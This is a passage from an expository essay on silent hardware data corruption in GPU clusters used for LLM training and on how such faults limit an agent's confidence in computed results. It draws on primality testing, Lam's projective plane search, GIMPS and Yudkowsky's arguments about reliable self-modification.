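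### Why an average rate misleads

Suppose an agent scores plans on 5,000 cores, each scoring a million plans a day, and 1,000 of the day's five billion scores are wrong. The average error rate is one in five million. The errors might be random and spread evenly over the cores, or they might all come from one defective core that always scores a certain type of plan incorrectly, where that type makes up one in every thousand plans.

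| | Errors spread evenly | One defective core |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate on a typical core | 1 in 5 million | 0 |
| Error rate on the worst core | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Error rate on that core for the affected type of plan | 1 in 5 million | 100% |
| Wrong scores that are wrong again when the same core repeats them | about one in 14 years | all 1,000 every day |

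If one core in a fleet of 5,000 is defective, the average error rate greatly overstates the risk for the other 4,999 and greatly understates it for the defective one. As with Rowhammer, recomputing a score on the defective core may only give the same wrong result.

If errors cluster, a first error is strong evidence that the same core will fail again on similar inputs, whereas a random error provides almost no information about the next calculation. Clustered errors are also easier to eliminate, because removing one core from the fleet gets rid of them all, which is not possible when errors are spread evenly.

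Moving the calculation to another core works in this example because the other 4,999 are healthy, but it would not help against a mistake in the chip's design. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a system for finding processor defects, distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which are inherent to a design. Two chips of the same design can give the same wrong answer, so an agent needs a chip of a different design to check independently for a logic bug.

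Real defects lie between the two columns of the table. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's training clusters. On each GPU, they reran the exact work that had first raised an alarm and counted how often the result was wrong. The error rates ranged from 100% to about one in 100 million. Repeating a calculation on the same GPU and comparing the answers would therefore expose some defects almost at once and others only after a very long time. It would never expose a defect that always gives the same wrong answer.

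### Corruption in AI training

Training a large language model can keep thousands of GPUs busy for months, so it exposes defects that a smaller job would probably miss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two developers. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in all, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, so those six were about 1.4% of the total.

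Meta's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they include only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced to its source. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that looks for corruption that this count excludes. Training often computes the same intermediate result twice to save memory, and the system checks that the two versions match exactly. It also uses checksums to identify suspicious matrix multiplications, which it repeats later when the GPU is idle.

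Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of them caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate. As engineers removed the bad GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second. Other checks found only one more faulty GPU, although Lei and colleagues cannot rule out other undetected errors.

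*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Zheng and colleagues, reports 6,096 "implicit errors" at the same company in three months. These are not confirmed cases of hardware corruption, so they can't be compared with the 18 incidents.

All 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from faults that recurred on the same GPU. This is good evidence that recurring defects cause most of the corruption that gets past hardware protection in training, but it may understate random faults. The system checks only a sample of some operations, so it is more likely to miss a one-time error caused by a stray particle than a defect that keeps producing errors.

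Several of the defects depended on the data. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings, and one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they rescaled the inputs, errors appeared only in certain ranges of values. In another case, an execution unit made errors only when it used its matrix circuits, not when it did the same arithmetic on its vector circuits.

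Zheng and colleagues found similar patterns, and also that defects can develop with age. Only a quarter of the defects they found showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after around a year of use. Temperature readings, clock speeds and ECC counts looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs. They report that the errors did not come from memory, which ECC protected, but Lei and colleagues found a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC had failed to flag.

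Standard tests miss many of these defects. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of their defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines, and the vendor's diagnostics caught only two. Those machines had passed earlier screening, so they were bound to be hard cases. One faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

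Measuring a defect can also change how often it causes errors. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results in detail, the error rates of two GPUs fell, probably because the extra work altered the timing. Ma and colleagues found that one machine rarely erred when they paused to compare results after each part of a layer, but erred at every training step when they compared less often. They attribute the difference to the lower load on the chip when they paused more often. An agent that checks itself closely may therefore underestimate how often it errs when it isn't checking.

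A fault model that covers such defects must allow for a particular device giving wrong results on particular data. An agent doesn't obviously need more physics than that, since the ByteDance engineers found defective GPUs by comparing outputs, without modeling transistors. But they learned which inputs triggered a fault only by experimenting on the hardware, and no list written in advance would have included those ranges of values.

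### What a wrong value does to a language model

The effect of a flipped bit depends greatly on its position. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent that sets its scale, and 23 for a fraction that gives its digits. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Wang and colleagues found that faulty processors mostly flipped fraction bits, so many of the resulting errors were small and hard to detect by looking for implausible values.

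A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by scoring every possible next token. If the model picks the token with the highest score, a small error in the scores usually doesn't change its choice unless the top two are nearly tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, so if one changes, the rest of the text may differ completely.

Experiments on training show a similar mixture of harmless and serious effects. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one running the same calculations. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values output by one type of layer were wrong, while some other machines made almost no errors. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the errors never added up to more than 5.1% of the gradient, the signal that determines how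 training adjusts the model.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss (a measure of a model's error) was almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the weights didn't diverge for 450 steps and then did so quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some of those machines erred far more often than others. The team concludes that the corruption only nudged training onto a different path, and that the training process then amplified the difference.

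The same team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the models' answers differed no more than if the training examples had been reordered. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of common-sense questions, and the resulting model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. The experiment shows what corruption can do, but it doesn't measure how often corruption happens, because all 15 machines had already failed tests.

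Researchers can study many more cases by injecting faults deliberately. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes injected faults that caused brief jumps in loss, invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, and lasting changes to the model's weights. Recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the location of a fault matters most in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions. Faults in the part of the attention mechanism that decides which tokens are relevant to each other had the most persistent effects.

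Such experiments are only as realistic as the faults they inject. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in individual gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, and only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or invalid numbers. An agent that modelled only single-bit flips would therefore leave out most of the bit-flip events, and checking only for infinite or invalid numbers would miss almost all of the corrupted results.

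### Different results from healthy machines

Machines without faults can also get different results for the same sum. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so a computer rounds after each addition, and the order of additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the numbers the format can represent near that value are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the machine subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

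A GPU splits a long sum among many units that finish in a varying order, so the same program can return slightly different totals on each run. Zheng and colleagues measured two larger sources of variation in training. One is a failed network card, which can make the software route data differently and so change the order in which it adds results from different GPUs. The other is the number of GPUs. Moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did.

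Software bugs can produce the same symptoms as hardware faults. Lei and colleagues' system once flagged an apparent hardware fault that was caused by a bug in the training software, which wrote data outside its allotted memory. Conversely, Zheng and colleagues describe engineers spending days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code when a GPU was at fault. In one case, the engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. They suspected the hardware only because of this irregularity.

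Engineers can remove most of the harmless variation by fixing the order of operations. Zheng and colleagues report that this had no measurable effect on training speed and cut debugging time by 70%, because any remaining difference between two runs then indicated a real fault. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses bit-by-bit comparison to debug training software.

If the specification S is a sum of real numbers, rounding will usually make the returned score H differ slightly from it, even on a perfect machine. An agent can account for this without representing any voltages, by including rounding in its abstract machine and allowing for more than one order of addition. The case of the network card is less clear, because every addition was correct but a physical failure determined which of several permitted results the program returned. An agent that wanted to predict the exact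 result would have to know about the card.

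## The limit that hardware error sets on an agent's certainty

An agent can't be surer of a computed answer than it is that the computation ran correctly. If its processor makes an error once in a trillion runs, a single run can't justify putting the chance of a wrong answer at one in 10³⁰, even if the program's mathematics implies that figure. The exact limit also depends on what the agent believed beforehand and on which wrong answers a fault tends to produce. Either can shift the limit by several orders of magnitude.

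### Small probabilities and the arguments behind them

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the underlying rule for scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance that an experiment destroys the Earth at one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound, and it leaves out the chance that the argument is flawed. Let A be the claim in question and X the statement that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

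$$P(A) = P(A \mid X)\,P(X) + P(A \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)$$

where ¬X means that the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise.

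One in a thousand may be an optimistic estimate of how often scientific papers are flawed. A study of retractions in biomedicine estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety analysis of a particle collider needed about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough on its own to support such a number.

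The rule applies to a computer if X is the statement that the computation ran correctly. Call the chance of a fault h. If A is a claim that the agent accepts because of the computation, then

$$P(\neg A) \;\geq\; h \cdot P(\neg A \mid \neg X)$$

The agent's doubt about claim A can't fall below the chance of a hardware fault multiplied by the chance that A is false given a fault. This holds even if the mathematics assigns A a probability of exactly 1.

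### A primality test on an imperfect machine

The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to find large prime numbers, picks a random number called a base and uses it in a calculation that every prime passes. A composite number, which is a product of smaller numbers, passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so its chance of passing k rounds with independent bases is at most 4⁻ᵏ. The older Solovay–Strassen test has a limit of one half per round, according to *Carmichael Numbers*, a page of notes hosted at Stanford, so it needs twice as many rounds for the same guarantee.

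A composite can also get the verdict "probably prime" because of a hardware fault. Let q be the chance that a fault, if there is one, produces this particular wrong verdict. Then

$$P(\text{"probably prime"} \mid \text{composite}) \;\leq\; 4^{-k} + hq$$

The table takes h to be one in a trillion, purely for illustration, and makes the pessimistic assumption that q is 1.

| Rounds | Limit from the mathematics | Limit with hardware faults |
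|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 25 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 50 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |

Rounds beyond about 20 add almost no safety. An agent that knew only its abstract machine would go from 20 rounds to 50 and believe this made it 10¹⁸ times safer.

These figures give the chance of the verdict when the number is composite, not the chance that the number is composite given the verdict. The two are nearly equal only if the agent began with even odds. Among odd numbers of about 1,024 bits, composites outnumber primes by roughly 354 to 1. For a random number from this group, the hardware floor on the chance that it is composite given the verdict is therefore about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

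The assumption that q is 1 matters even more, and it is surely too pessimistic. Each round compares a huge remainder with a few special values. If a fault corrupts the arithmetic, the result will almost certainly be another huge remainder, and the program will correctly report a composite. A fault has to hit something like the stored verdict to make the program report the wrong one. If only one fault in a million does this, the floor drops to 10⁻¹⁸ and extra rounds remain useful up to about 30.

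The same reasoning makes the opposite mistake, calling a prime composite, more likely. Mathematically, the test never does this, so a verdict of "composite" is a proof. But corrupted arithmetic will make almost any prime appear composite, so q is close to 1 when the number is prime.

Programmers noticed this limit long ago. Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, first published in 1985, discusses it in a footnote on the Fermat test, a simple test for prime numbers. The blog post *mathematics and engineering* reproduces the footnote. Certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, can fool the test, but only 255 of them are below 100 million. For very large numbers chosen at random, Abelson and Sussman put the chance of meeting one below the chance that cosmic radiation makes the computer err. In their view, someone who rejects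 the algorithm because of Carmichael numbers but not because of cosmic radiation is thinking as a mathematician rather than an engineer. *Primes*, a section of an online number theory textbook, makes the same comparison for repeated tests but adds that bugs are still a concern.

### Most faults leave the answer alone

Thomas Hales, a mathematician known for computer-assisted proofs, estimated the number of memory errors in a famous calculation about E8, a large and highly symmetrical mathematical structure. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how often mathematics goes wrong, quotes his figures. The calculation ran for 77 hours and used 64 gigabytes of memory, and at a typical error rate Hales expected about 40 flipped bits. Mathematicians have since repeated the calculation about five times with identical results.

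If every flipped bit had spoiled the answer, the chance of one clean run would have been about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 in 10¹⁸. So almost all the expected errors must have been harmless, been repaired, or never happened. An agent that took the raw fault rate as its chance of being wrong would have thrown away a correct result. To set its confidence properly, it must estimate how faults affect the particular program it ran, because a single error rate for the machine doesn't include that information.

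### What repetition adds

Suppose an agent runs the calculation r times and gets the same answer every time. If the runs fail independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is hʳ. If h is one in a trillion, a second run would lower the floor from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴. Ord and colleagues likewise point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt that the first one leaves.

Some faults hit every run. If c is the chance of such a common-cause failure, the chance that all the runs are wrong is approximately

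$$c + h^r$$

If c is 10⁻¹⁵, the second run lowers the floor only to 10⁻¹⁵, and a third doesn't lower it further. Running the calculation on a different core or chip design, or with a different program, can reduce c.

Repeated runs of a program can agree so often that the agreement becomes suspicious. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* cites work by Gunn and colleagues for the idea that there can be too much evidence for a claim. If a program errs in 1.5% of its runs, and the runs are independent, it will return the same answer 1,000 times in a row only about once in 3.7 million attempts. Suppose an agent sees this happen, and there was initially a one in 10,000 chance that the machine was just returning a stored copy of its first answer. That explanation is now more than 99% likely, and if it is correct, the agent has the evidence of only one run.

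### The projective plane of order 10

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two lines meet at exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points. Mathematicians can build such planes whenever n is a power of a prime, and a theorem rules out order 6. The smallest order these results don't settle is 10. A plane of that order would have 111 points and 111 lines, so one can write it as a 111-by-111 grid of zeros and ones.

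Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, reported a computer search that completed the case against the existence of such planes. Their programs built 639,624 essentially different partial grids and tried to extend each one to a full plane, but none could be completed. The hardest cases took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer.

The computer that ran Lam's search reportedly made an undetected error about once every thousand hours. At this rate, the search had about a 14% chance of running without one. In *Is This Really the End?*, part of his account of the project, Lam expects two or three errors and asks how anyone should receive a "proof" that almost certainly contains several. The team caught one error by chance when they reran the last 1,000 cases (called A2s) after a hardware failure and found that the counts for the final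 case had changed.

Lam and colleagues still thought a wrong conclusion very unlikely. A plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 of the configurations from which the search starts, and the search would miss the plane only if errors spoiled all of them. In the worst case, all 24,675 would be versions of a single A2. A random error would have about a one in 500,000 chance of hitting that A2, so the chance that three errors would make the search miss the plane was about one in 200,000. The team expected the configurations to yield at least two different A2s, which would make the chance far smaller.

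In the bound, h was about 86%, but the chance that a fault would hide an existing plane was tiny. *computer proofs*, a discussion post from the time, reports that Lam was fairly confident in the result, partly because it agreed with mathematical intuition.

The estimate assumed that errors were random and that each affected one A2. It covered only hardware errors, and Lam and colleagues said programming errors were far more common. They had compared two programs on selected cases and checked their counts for consistency, and found no sign of a mistake.

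Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated the search with general-purpose logic solvers and also found no plane. But their counts of A2s differed from those of the 1989 search in 8 of the 45 cases. In seven of these, the 1989 search listed more A2s, which would be harmless if the extras were duplicates. In the eighth, it listed 5,958, while Bright and colleagues found 8,040. If the new count is right, the 1989 search never tried about a quarter of the starting points in that case. The overall totals differ by only 549 because the surpluses nearly cancel the shortfall.

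Nobody knows the cause, since the original code and data no longer exist. If each random fault affected one A2, two or three faults could not remove 2,000 of them. In another case, the original count was 1,010 and the new one was 505. Because the new count is exactly half the original, the error looks more like a flaw in how the program recognised equivalent grids than like a flipped bit.

An independent search in 2011 had also found no plane, but its total matched neither of the others. Bright (2026) adds in *Can We Trust the Machine?* that this search had supposedly ruled out a partial plane of 51 columns, which the logic solver then found. So two searches reached the same conclusion although both seem to have contained mistakes. Their agreement was weaker evidence than hʳ suggests, because a search that skips part of its work returns "nothing found", just as a complete search does when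 there is nothing to find.

The new search produced 110 tebibytes of proofs, and a separate program checked them in about 33,000 processor-core hours. According to Bright, a reader no longer has to trust any search code but must still trust the translation of the problem into logic. Bright and colleagues also rely on some older theoretical results that no computer has verified.

### Error rates in the search for Mersenne primes

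Two matching results are much stronger evidence when a faulty run could have produced any of a vast number of answers. One example is the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers have used their own computers since 1996 to look for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1. For most of that time they used the Lucas–Lehmer test, which starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2ᴾ − 1. The candidate is prime exactly when the result after P − 2 steps is zero. For P = 7, the sequence runs 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 127 is prime.

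For the exponents GIMPS tests, a primality test takes tens of millions of squarings, and one uncorrected error can ruin the result. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate at about 1.5% for runs that reported no serious problem and about 50% for runs that did. The tests run on home computers under heavy load for long periods, so these rates are much higher than a data centre should expect for a short calculation.

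Even so, a first verdict of "composite" was very reliable because primes are so rare. In an example from GIMPS, a candidate with an exponent near 10 million has a 1 in 91,623 chance of being prime. At an error rate of 1.5%, a composite verdict on that candidate is wrong about once in six million times. But the project exists to find primes, and the first test would miss about 1.5% of them, which matters to anyone who wants a complete list.

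GIMPS therefore ran each test again on another computer and compared the last 64 bits of the final number. Both runs would be wrong in about one in 4,400 pairs, but random faults would almost never produce a false match, because two unrelated errors end in the same 64 bits only about once in 18 billion billion times. A bug in the program could still make both runs wrong in the same way, so GIMPS shifted the starting number by a random amount to make the two runs process completely different data.

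In 2018 GIMPS adopted a different test with a built-in error check, which made results more than 99.999% reliable. Hardware errors were then rare enough that other causes set the limit, and second runs were still necessary at first because of bugs and forged results. GIMPS still checks claimed primes strictly. When a volunteer found the largest known prime in October 2024, the project spent a week confirming it with several programs on several kinds of hardware.

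### Whether an agent may be certain of a theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in his essay "Infinite Certainty" (2008) that nobody should assign a probability of 1 to anything, even to 2 + 2 = 4. A person who claims to be 99.99% sure should be able to make 10,000 equally confident statements and be wrong about once. A claim of complete certainty would require an unlimited number of statements without error. A computer with hardware faults cannot meet that standard. If faults spoil one result in a trillion, ten trillion results will include about ten wrong ones, even if every program is perfect.

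The test allows extreme confidence in some cases. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's own point that we couldn't run lotteries if we couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million. Someone can predict that each of ten million tickets will lose and be wrong only once. The low probability of winning comes from the lottery's known structure, so these predictions don't need ten million separate arguments.

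A more serious objection is that the ordinary rules of probability require certainty about logical truths. They assign probability 1 to "A or not A" and to every other theorem. An agent that gave a theorem a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹² would sell a ticket for slightly less than the dollar it is bound to pay, and would be certain to lose money, though only a trillionth of a dollar. An agent that gave the theorem a probability of 1 would stake everything it had on it, even on the rare occasions when a hardware fault had produced the "proof".

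In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen considers a thinker who reasons perfectly but has good evidence that she might not. If she takes that evidence seriously, she must be less than certain of theorems she has correctly proved, which breaks the rules of probability. If she stays certain, she ignores evidence about herself. Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict, so even a perfect reasoner may be unable to satisfy all of them.

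An agent on a computer cannot rule out a hardware error even when its hardware works, because a correct run can look exactly like a faulty one from inside. To keep its mathematics tidy, it could treat a theorem as certain within that mathematics and doubt only whether the word "proved" in its memory is correct. But when it has to bet on the theorem, it needs a single probability, which should include that doubt.

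### Hume's regress

If an agent should doubt its reasoning, it seems that it should also doubt the reasoning it used to measure that doubt. David Hume made this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section on scepticism with regard to reason. The rules of a demonstrative science such as arithmetic are certain, he wrote, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so even a proof gives only probability. A careful person then estimates how often she errs, but that estimate is also fallible and needs another correction, and so on without end. Hume thought that each correction weakens the original belief, and that together they must reduce it to nothing.

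He observed that people who can find no error in the argument still go on believing things, because by nature they can't help judging, just as they can't help breathing. This explains why people escape the regress, but it doesn't show that they are right to, and it doesn't help someone designing an artificial agent.

An endless series of doubts need not reduce an agent's belief to zero, because each level of doubt may remove a smaller share than the last. If the reductions are 1%, then 0.01%, then 0.0001% and so on, belief never falls below about 98.99%, however many levels there are. If every level instead removed 1% of the remaining belief, half would be gone after 69 levels, and the rest would shrink toward zero.

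Multiplying in this way is also a mistake, because it treats a faulty argument as if its conclusion must be false. The second term in the formula from Ord and colleagues accounts for the chance that the conclusion is true even if the argument fails. Doubt about the argument should therefore move the agent's probability for the conclusion back towards its value before the calculation, which is rarely zero. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports an editor's remark that most new mathematical results are true, although perhaps half of their proofs are wrong.

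Uncertainty about an error rate need not make an agent less confident. An agent that thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% should use the average, 1%, as if it knew that was the rate. But an estimate of a very small rate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the agent is 99% sure that its rate is 10⁻¹² but allows a 1% chance that it is 10⁻⁶, the average is about 10⁻⁸. Doubting the estimate therefore raises the floor on the agent's uncertainty by a large but finite factor, about 10,000.

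Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's figure of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still makes the overall probability about one in ten million. They also concede that no argument can fully allow for its own possible failure, since that would take a further argument at a higher level.

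### An agent that measures its own error rate

An agent that computes its error rate on the hardware it is measuring can still limit its doubt, as long as the faults are random. Suppose it finds a rate h, and the calculation of h also has a chance h of being wrong. In the worst case, an error in that calculation means the main result is certainly wrong too. This adds at most h to the agent's doubt, for a total of 2h. Doubting that correction adds at most h², and the next level adds at most h³. If h is one in a trillion, all the levels after the second together add about 10⁻²⁴, so the agent can double its estimate and ignore them.

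A defect that the agent's own tests can't detect is much worse. One Google core encrypted data incorrectly and could decrypt only its own output. An agent running on that core could encrypt and decrypt test data a trillion times, record no errors and put its error rate below 10⁻¹². A healthy core would produce the same record, so the test doesn't change the probability that the agent is running on a defective one. The agent has to estimate that probability from outside evidence, such as Alibaba Cloud's finding that one in 29,000 processors was faulty in service. If such a defect had a one in a thousand chance of spoiling the calculation in question, the lower limit on the agent's probability of error would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, some 30,000 times the bound it got from its own tests.

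So the agent avoids Hume's regress, but its confidence depends on evidence that it can't get by introspection. It needs results from other machines, or at least a prior probability of hidden defects that successful self-tests can't reduce to zero. Its designers could supply that probability as a single number, without describing the transistors. The agent still has to use its own hardware to combine that number with its other knowledge, so, like a person relying on their own brain, it can only trust the result provisionally and stay open to outside correction.

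## Trusting later computations and later versions of oneself

An agent with long-term plans relies on many computations that it hasn't done yet, some of them by programs that it hasn't written yet. Suppose a chain of N steps succeeds only if every step does, and each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chain then fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each step independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a billion steps is about 0.1%. If the chance per step is one in a billion, it rises to about 63%. A risk that an agent could sensibly ignore in a single calculation may therefore make an error likely in a long enough chain of calculations.

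A step can be anything from one instruction to a complete rewrite of the agent's program, and it is hard to make large steps this safe. ByteDance's engineers found about one corruption incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours of training. If each rewrite took 1,000 GPU-hours on similar hardware, about one rewrite in 1,900 would include an incident, and a chain of 10,000 rewrites would include about five. Most incidents would probably do little harm, but an error in a rewrite can last because the faulty version of the agent writes the next version.

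### A billion self-modifications

Yudkowsky wanted an agent that could modify itself a billion times in succession with no significant independent chance of critical failure at each step. The word "independent" is important. An agent may have some doubt that applies to every step equally, for instance about the axioms it reasons from. If c is the chance that this shared assumption is wrong and ruins the whole chain, the total chance of failure is

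$$c + (1-c)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

If the shared doubt c is 1% and each step's separate chance of failure p is one in a trillion, a chain of a billion steps fails with a probability of about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the shared doubt, which counts only once however long the chain is. So Yudkowsky wanted the last version of the agent to be about as trustworthy as the first, not certain to be right.

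Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared an AI changing its own code with engineers verifying a chip design. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its maker can't patch it after selling it, so engineers guide a computer to a formal proof that the design is correct, and a machine checks every step. He wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. People would miss errors in a proof that long, and proof-finding programs of the time couldn't find one unaided because the number of possibilities grew exponentially. An advanced AI might combine the engineers' inventiveness with the checker's reliability, and so keep its goals stable through many such changes.

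Hardware errors weaken his claim about long proofs less than one might expect. If a checker errs once in a trillion steps, it has a 1% chance of erring at least once in ten billion steps. Most of these errors would make it reject a valid proof, which would only require running it again. The checker would accept a proof with one invalid step only if it erred on that step or corrupted its final verdict, and the chance of this hardly depends on the length of the proof.

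The comparison is a weaker guide to physical machines. A proof about a design can rule out logic bugs in every chip built to it, but not defects in individual chips, like those Alibaba Cloud found.

### Statistics or proof

In June 2013 Yudkowsky posted a paper on LessWrong about "tiling" agents, which build successors that resemble themselves as one tile resembles the next. In the discussion, a critic agreed with the goal of a lasting guarantee but doubted that it required mathematical logic. He suggested using a martingale instead, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value.

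Another participant worked out how this might apply. Let X_t be a measure of the agent's quality after t modifications. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0 means a catastrophe from which the agent never recovers. Suppose the agent acts so that the expected value of X never falls. Because X is at most 1, its expected value can't be greater than the chance that it is above 0. For any later time t′,

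$$P(X_{t'} > 0) \;\geq\; E[X_{t'}] \;\geq\; X_t$$

An agent that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even if every step is somewhat random.

The participant who derived this thought it mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't explain how to keep expected quality from falling. The critic replied that a restatement can be useful. This one suggests that an agent should take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Hardware faults make the condition harder to meet, because a stray particle almost never improves a program. The agent would have to offset each expected loss, for example by finding and repairing damage.

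Yudkowsky asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that establishing a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a general optimization problem by testing would take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials, and that even then the trials would have to match the situations the agent later met to the hundredth decimal place. The critic answered that statistics can provide that degree of confidence for some claims, such as that two averages differ by at most 0.01. He added that if a problem has no structure that statistics can use, nobody can prove anything about it either.

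Both were right, but about different quantities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.2 million independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1 are enough to estimate its average to within 0.01, with only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a larger error. But an average accurate to 0.01 is almost useless for detecting a catastrophe that happens once in a billion steps. If a million independent tests produce no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still about three in a million, which is far too high for a chain of a billion steps.

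Yudkowsky said he would accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per modification from any method whose assumptions were true. The only way he saw to reach that probability was to start with transistors that rarely fail and then prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong.

### Surviving any single fault

Suppose a modification depends on n parts, each of which fails with probability q, independently of the others. When nq is small, the chance that at least one part fails is about nq, and the chance that at least two fail is about

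$$\frac{(nq)^2}{2}$$

If a program has a million parts and each fails once in 10¹⁵ modifications, the chance that at least one fails during a given modification is about nq = 10⁻⁹. If any failure is fatal, a billion modifications have a 63% chance of ending in disaster. If the program can survive any single failure, the chance of disaster falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ per modification, or about one in two billion over a billion modifications.

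To reach 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with a program that survives any single fault, the chance of a fault would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁰, because surviving one fault roughly squares a small probability. With a million parts, each could fail only about once in 10⁵⁶ modifications. The formula for Gaussian noise gives that rate for one switching event when the margin is about 16 standard deviations, which may be why the idea seemed feasible. A program could also reach 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with the original parts, but it would have to survive any ten simultaneous faults.

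The proof's fault model assumes only that at most one instruction goes wrong at a time. Without modeling voltages, the proof has to show that the program still does what it should, whichever instruction goes wrong and whatever wrong value it produces.

Even so, a program that satisfies it is hard to write. Von Neumann's majority gate can't be more reliable than the gate that produces its final output, and a program that ends by writing one unprotected answer has the same weakness. The program has to deliver several copies of its answer, and whatever acts on the answer has to compare them.

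The program must also repair each fault before the next one occurs. In the example above, a chain of a billion modifications has one failure on average. If failed parts stay failed, tolerating one fault lowers the risk only from 63% (the chance of at least one failure) to about 26% (the chance of two or more).

### When faults come together

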